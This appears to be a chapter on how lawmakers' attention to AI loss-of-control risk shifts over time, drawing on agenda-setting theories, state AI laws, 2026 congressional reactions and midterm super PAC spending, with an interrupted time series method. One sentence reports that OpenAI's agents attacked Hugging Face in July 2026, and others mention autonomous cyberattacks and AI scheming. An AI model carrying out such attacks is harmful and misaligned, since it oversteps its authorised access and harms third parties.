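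The European Union has gone beyond declarations by giving officials legal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of the most capable models and evaluate the models itself. The code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists loss of control among the risks these developers should assess, separately from cyberattacks and weapons. But outside experts drafted the code, so its precision mainly shows what those experts knew.

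One of those experts was Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and advises both Britain's AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project. When British and EU officials describe loss of control in similar terms, they may have reached the same conclusion separately or may both have listened to Bengio.

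## How attention shifts over time and between actors

Politicians' worries about AI come from scientists such as Bengio, but also from voters, journalists, companies and rival parties, and how much politicians listen to each group changes from month to month. A legislator who warns about loss of control in the week after an incident may have dropped the subject a few months later. Knowing why so many of her colleagues were talking about AI that week helps in judging what her warning shows about her understanding.

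### Three accounts of rising and falling attention

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that the American public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for long. At first, only experts know about the problem. Then an alarming event draws the public's attention, and people are eager to solve it. Interest declines as they learn how much they would have to give up for a solution. The problem ends up in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted from Matthew Cahn's summary of the cycle). If AI follows this cycle, demands for rules will surge after an incident and weaken as people hear that rules could delay useful products or help China, even though the danger may be just as great.

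The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked why attention sometimes leads to a law but usually does not. He described three streams that develop mostly independently: problems people have noticed, proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the national mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates with a proposal ready can get it passed. On this account, an AI incident changes little by itself. If a window does open, Congress may pass whichever bill is ready, even one that would not have prevented the incident.

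Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied American nuclear power in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991). For years, a small group of officials, companies and friendly committees ran nuclear policy, and most people associated nuclear power with progress. Critics then persuaded the public to associate it with danger and took their case to other committees, regulators and courts. The old group soon lost control. On this account, AI policy will hardly change for years and then change abruptly, when people start to see AI differently and new institutions take charge of it.

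Legislators would talk about AI much more after a shock under all three accounts, so the rise itself cannot show which is right, but what happens in the following months is more informative. If talk fades and nothing passes, Downs's account fits best. If Congress quickly passes a bill written before the shock, Kingdon's fits best. If a new committee or agency takes over the subject and keeps it after the public has lost interest, that favours Baumgartner and Jones's account.

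### From the first caucuses to September 2026

Few members of Congress had much to do with AI in 2016. According to Jacobson and colleagues, in 2017 some House members founded an AI caucus, an informal group for members interested in the subject, and senators founded one in 2019. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) found only 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, less than one per member per year. Almost none of the tweets in early 2017 mentioned ethics or competition with other countries, but by the end of 2019 about half mentioned ethics and about a quarter mentioned competition.

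ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew many more politicians' attention to AI. Congressional committees heard far more witnesses on AI in 2023 than in 2022. In August 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence.

In May 2024, Chuck Schumer published a bipartisan roadmap for AI legislation, based on his private briefings for senators. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once, noting that some people at one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic.

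This near-silence is poor evidence that the authors had never heard the argument, since they recorded the disagreement about it. They may have left it out because it divided their witnesses. An IBM executive had told one briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk or that the country needed a licensing regime. A month before the roadmap, Mitt Romney and three other senators had proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney doubted that the plan would pass that year, telling Roll Call that "we move as slow as molasses", so in Kingdon's terms he had a problem and a proposal but no policy window.

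In 2025, US policymakers' attention shifted to winning the competition over AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and senators at the May hearing with Sam Altman spoke mostly about beating China. Competition was already a growing theme in messages from members of Congress in 2019.

Events in 2026 gave politicians more concrete things to worry about. Companies and intelligence officials briefed them on the hacking abilities of new models, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right.

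Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from the two companies' staff, and included lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully in debates about governing AI. Her examples include Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates money to federal agencies, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

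Some people on the list had engaged with the subject before. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill on testing AI models a year earlier, and Nathaniel Moran had asked one of the better questions at the June 2025 hearing on China. The statements Rozen quotes from the others contain little explanation. Kelly wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", which is good evidence of attention and some evidence of concern. Speaking up was also easier than a year earlier, because so many colleagues were doing it at once.

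Like Coxon, OpenAI tried to get legislators' attention that week. On 9 September, it emailed several congressional offices and urged members to pass a basic AI safety law, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A member who spoke on 10 September might have been reacting to the resignation, the email, the Hugging Face attack or her colleagues.

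People can easily give the latest event too much credit for a bill. Sources told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while". The resignation probably made an existing project more urgent, as Kingdon would expect.

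LaCasse also reports that House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, if they won the House. This plan fits Baumgartner and Jones's account better. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led the effort and faced likely resistance from Democrats on the committees that already oversaw AI, who stood to lose influence over it.

### Campaign money and the midterms

By the November elections, AI had become a campaign issue, and two rival networks of super PACs were spending heavily on it. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Public First, wanted stricter rules and got part of its money from Anthropic. The other, Leading the Future, wanted light federal regulation, and its backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

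According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two other races still undecided. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, often people with little record on AI, so its higher success rate does not mean that voters preferred its policies.

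The industry's side did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve that news organisations called. However, her total includes a lot of crypto money, with $166 million spent by the crypto group Fairshake alone. The AI groups had spent most of their money earlier. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. According to his figures, relayed by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, the two biggest networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

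In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Yet HR NEWS reports polls in which voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, because people can easily call an issue a major factor when they aren't asked to compare it with others, such as the cost of living. The question behind the 56% figure also combined AI with data centres, so it counted people who were angry about their electricity bills.

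Many winning candidates talked about data centres too. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. After the results, Greg Casar said that the Democratic majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Casar had separated misuse from loss of control quite carefully when he launched his bill to ban superintelligence, so the slogan understates what he knows, but a newly elected colleague could repeat it knowing only that the industry is unpopular.

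Campaign spending also affects how to interpret silence. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. A critic of the industry told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". If that worked, some legislators who understood the risk kept quiet about it in the summer. They may have felt safer speaking after November, when many of the industry's candidates had lost, and a researcher who counted their speeches could mistake their greater willingness to speak for better understanding.

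Elections can also change a legislature's knowledge by replacing its members, even if no individual member learns anything new. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who designed AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House. They have had to defend legal definitions against lobbyists, an experience that few members of Congress share. As of December 2026, they had not yet taken their seats, and the Democrats had not yet issued the subpoenas or created the select committee they had promised.

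### How an issue becomes partisan

Before ChatGPT, AI often escaped the usual fights between the parties. Jacobson and colleagues tried to find out why by studying four AI laws that US states passed between 2019 and 2022. They read the bills' histories and votes and analysed the testimony and debates. They identify four possible partisan triggers:

- **The problem.** Legislators can present the same software as a threat to privacy or as a cause of racial discrimination.
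- **The policy tool.** A duty to tell people about AI is less divisive than a regulator with powers to enforce rules.
- **The people involved.** Professors, civil rights groups and business lobbies prompt different reactions from each party.
- **The policy subsystem.** This is the established network of committees, officials and lobby groups that handles a subject such as policing or insurance, with its existing alliances and quarrels.

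Because AI touches so many subjects, advocates of a proposal have some choice about which policy subsystem considers it. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the one where the proposal has the best chance. For example, a supporter of rules on facial recognition could present them as a matter of policing or of protecting pupils.

Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. At a committee hearing, a Republican member denied that such bias existed, and a representative of defence lawyers called the bill "a solution in search of a problem". The sponsor, Greg Chaney, also a Republican, then began to emphasize that people should at least be able to see how the software weighed each factor. After he dropped the proof requirement, the legislature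 passed the bill unanimously.

Idaho's legislators had agreed to stop arguing about bias, so that vote did not mean they had reached a shared understanding of biased algorithms. One of the bill's strongest supporters also headed a trade group for companies that insure bail payments, which lose business when software recommends releasing people without bail. He spoke articulately about secret "black box" technology and had a commercial reason to do so.

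Illinois shows how a consensus can weaken. In 2019, the state legislature considered a bill that would require employers to notify applicants and get their consent if they used AI to analyse videos of job interviews. The bill passed a House committee without debate. On the House floor, a Democrat, Representative Williams, emphasised notification, and a Republican, C. D. Davidsmeyer, agreed that it was a good "personal protection bill". It passed with support from both parties.

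Another Democrat, Mary Flowers, thought that notifying applicants might do nothing about racial discrimination and could give employers cover to use the software. In 2021, the legislature took up an amendment that dealt with race directly. Companies that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires. At a committee hearing, a Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water".

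Wheeler pointed out that companies would pay no fee and need no certificate. Opponents replied that reporting was still a burden on small businesses. The amendment passed, though a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. The problem had changed from privacy to race and the tool from notification to reporting, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change lost the Republican votes.

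In Colorado, the order was reversed. A 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics appeared. A 2022 bill paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported it and only two industry witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the 2022 bill, although it was tougher.

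Those Republicans are unlikely to have learned much about algorithms in a year. The bill had moved to a different subsystem, with different witnesses. A researcher who used votes on AI bills to compare the parties' understanding would have reached a different conclusion each year. But four laws are too few to establish a general rule, and Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they would have missed any that failed because of partisanship.

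All four triggers were present in national politics by late 2026. Democrats were blaming billionaires while Republican leaders warned about China, proposals ranged from voluntary testing to prison sentences, rich donors had taken sides, and data centres had drawn AI into disputes about energy. If the parties divide further over loss of control, that will not show that one of them has stopped understanding the risk.

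### Who leads whom

Schiff tested whether public attention to AI leads congressional attention by comparing 1,477 messages from members of Congress with about 4.9 million public messages that used the hashtag #AI. He also included 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, ethics and competition. His statistical models accounted for the tendency of each week's total to resemble the previous week's.

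In weeks when public messages were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI, which Schiff reports as a 22% rise. (His totals imply a higher weekly average than the baseline he uses, which would make the rise nearer 16%.) A one-standard-deviation increase in congressional messages was associated with only a 2.4% rise in public ones. A second model, which included earlier weeks, also suggested that the public led Congress.

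The link was clear for messages about innovation but not for ethics or competition. The estimate for ethics was a 13% rise but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study does not show that Congress ignored the public on ethics. People who post with #AI also differ from the general public, and many are probably enthusiasts or marketers. A news event could also have prompted both Congress and the public, with the public reacting faster.

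Ethics rose only from about 5–6% to 8% of the public messages, so Congress's growing interest in it must have had other sources too. Academics are one possible source. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people in business 15 and politicians 14. Politicians wrote none of the 11 articles that were mainly about long-term risks, including existential ones.

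Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics lead the debate. But their counts show who wrote most, not who took up the topic first, and academics may have written most because editors prefer professors on technical subjects. Academics also disagreed among themselves. None of the articles by computer scientists focused on long-term risk, but one mathematician wrote four that did, so a Swedish politician who followed academics could have ended up with either view.

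### Telling a lasting rise from a spike

An interrupted time series compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. The usual formula is:

Y = a + b × t + c × After + d × (After × months since the event) + error

Y is the number of mentions in month t. The starting level is a, and the trend before the event is b. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so c is the jump at the event and d is the change in trend.

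Suppose that 10 members of a parliament raise loss of control every month for a year, and then an incident happens. Here are two invented versions of the next six months:

| Month after the incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting rise | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both versions average 20, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show the same increase of 10. The formula gives c = 10 and d = 0 for the lasting rise, but c ≈ 29 and d ≈ −7 for the spike, which represents a big jump followed by a steep decline. These values count the first month as zero months since the event.

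A straight line fits a spike badly, though, and this line would predict fewer than zero mentions in the seventh month. A better model replaces d with separate terms for the first two months. The lasting change, c, is then 0 for the spike and 10 for the lasting rise. Before they see the data, researchers should decide how many months to treat as temporary.

September 2026 would be a difficult month to analyse this way because the resignation, OpenAI's lobbying and the election campaign overlapped. The House was also in recess when Coxon's warning spread, so a count of floor speeches would have missed the first reactions. Comparing Congress with a parliament that heard the same warnings but faced no election would help separate the effect of the warnings from that of the campaign.

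### What a spike leaves behind

Spikes in attention often create organisations that outlast them. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that organisational activity in government peaks during or just after the period of greatest public concern. AI fits this pattern, since Britain and the United States both founded their safety institutes in the year after ChatGPT's release. An organisation can keep knowledge that politicians forget, but only while it keeps its experts. The American institute has struggled to keep a director.

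There is less evidence that individual politicians learned much from the 2023 spike in attention. American local officials became more worried about AI and more supportive of regulation that year, but their views on its specific effects did not clearly change. In later briefings in Britain, ControlAI still met people who thought that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme. Legislatures also lose some knowledge when informed members leave, as Romney did when he retired from the Senate in January 2025.

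Hawley and Blumenthal are a more encouraging example. They proposed licensing AI in 2023, when it was in the news, and kept working on it after many colleagues had shifted their attention to China. Their 2025 bill defines scheming, which suggests that someone in or near their offices kept learning about AI between spikes in attention.

Researchers could find out how common this is by giving the same legislators the four-part test in a quiet month, soon after an incident, and again a year later. If the average score went from 8 to 12 and back to 9, legislators would have kept a quarter of the gain. The first round has to come before the incident, and nobody knows when the next one will be, so the start of the new Congress in January 2027 would be a good time to begin.
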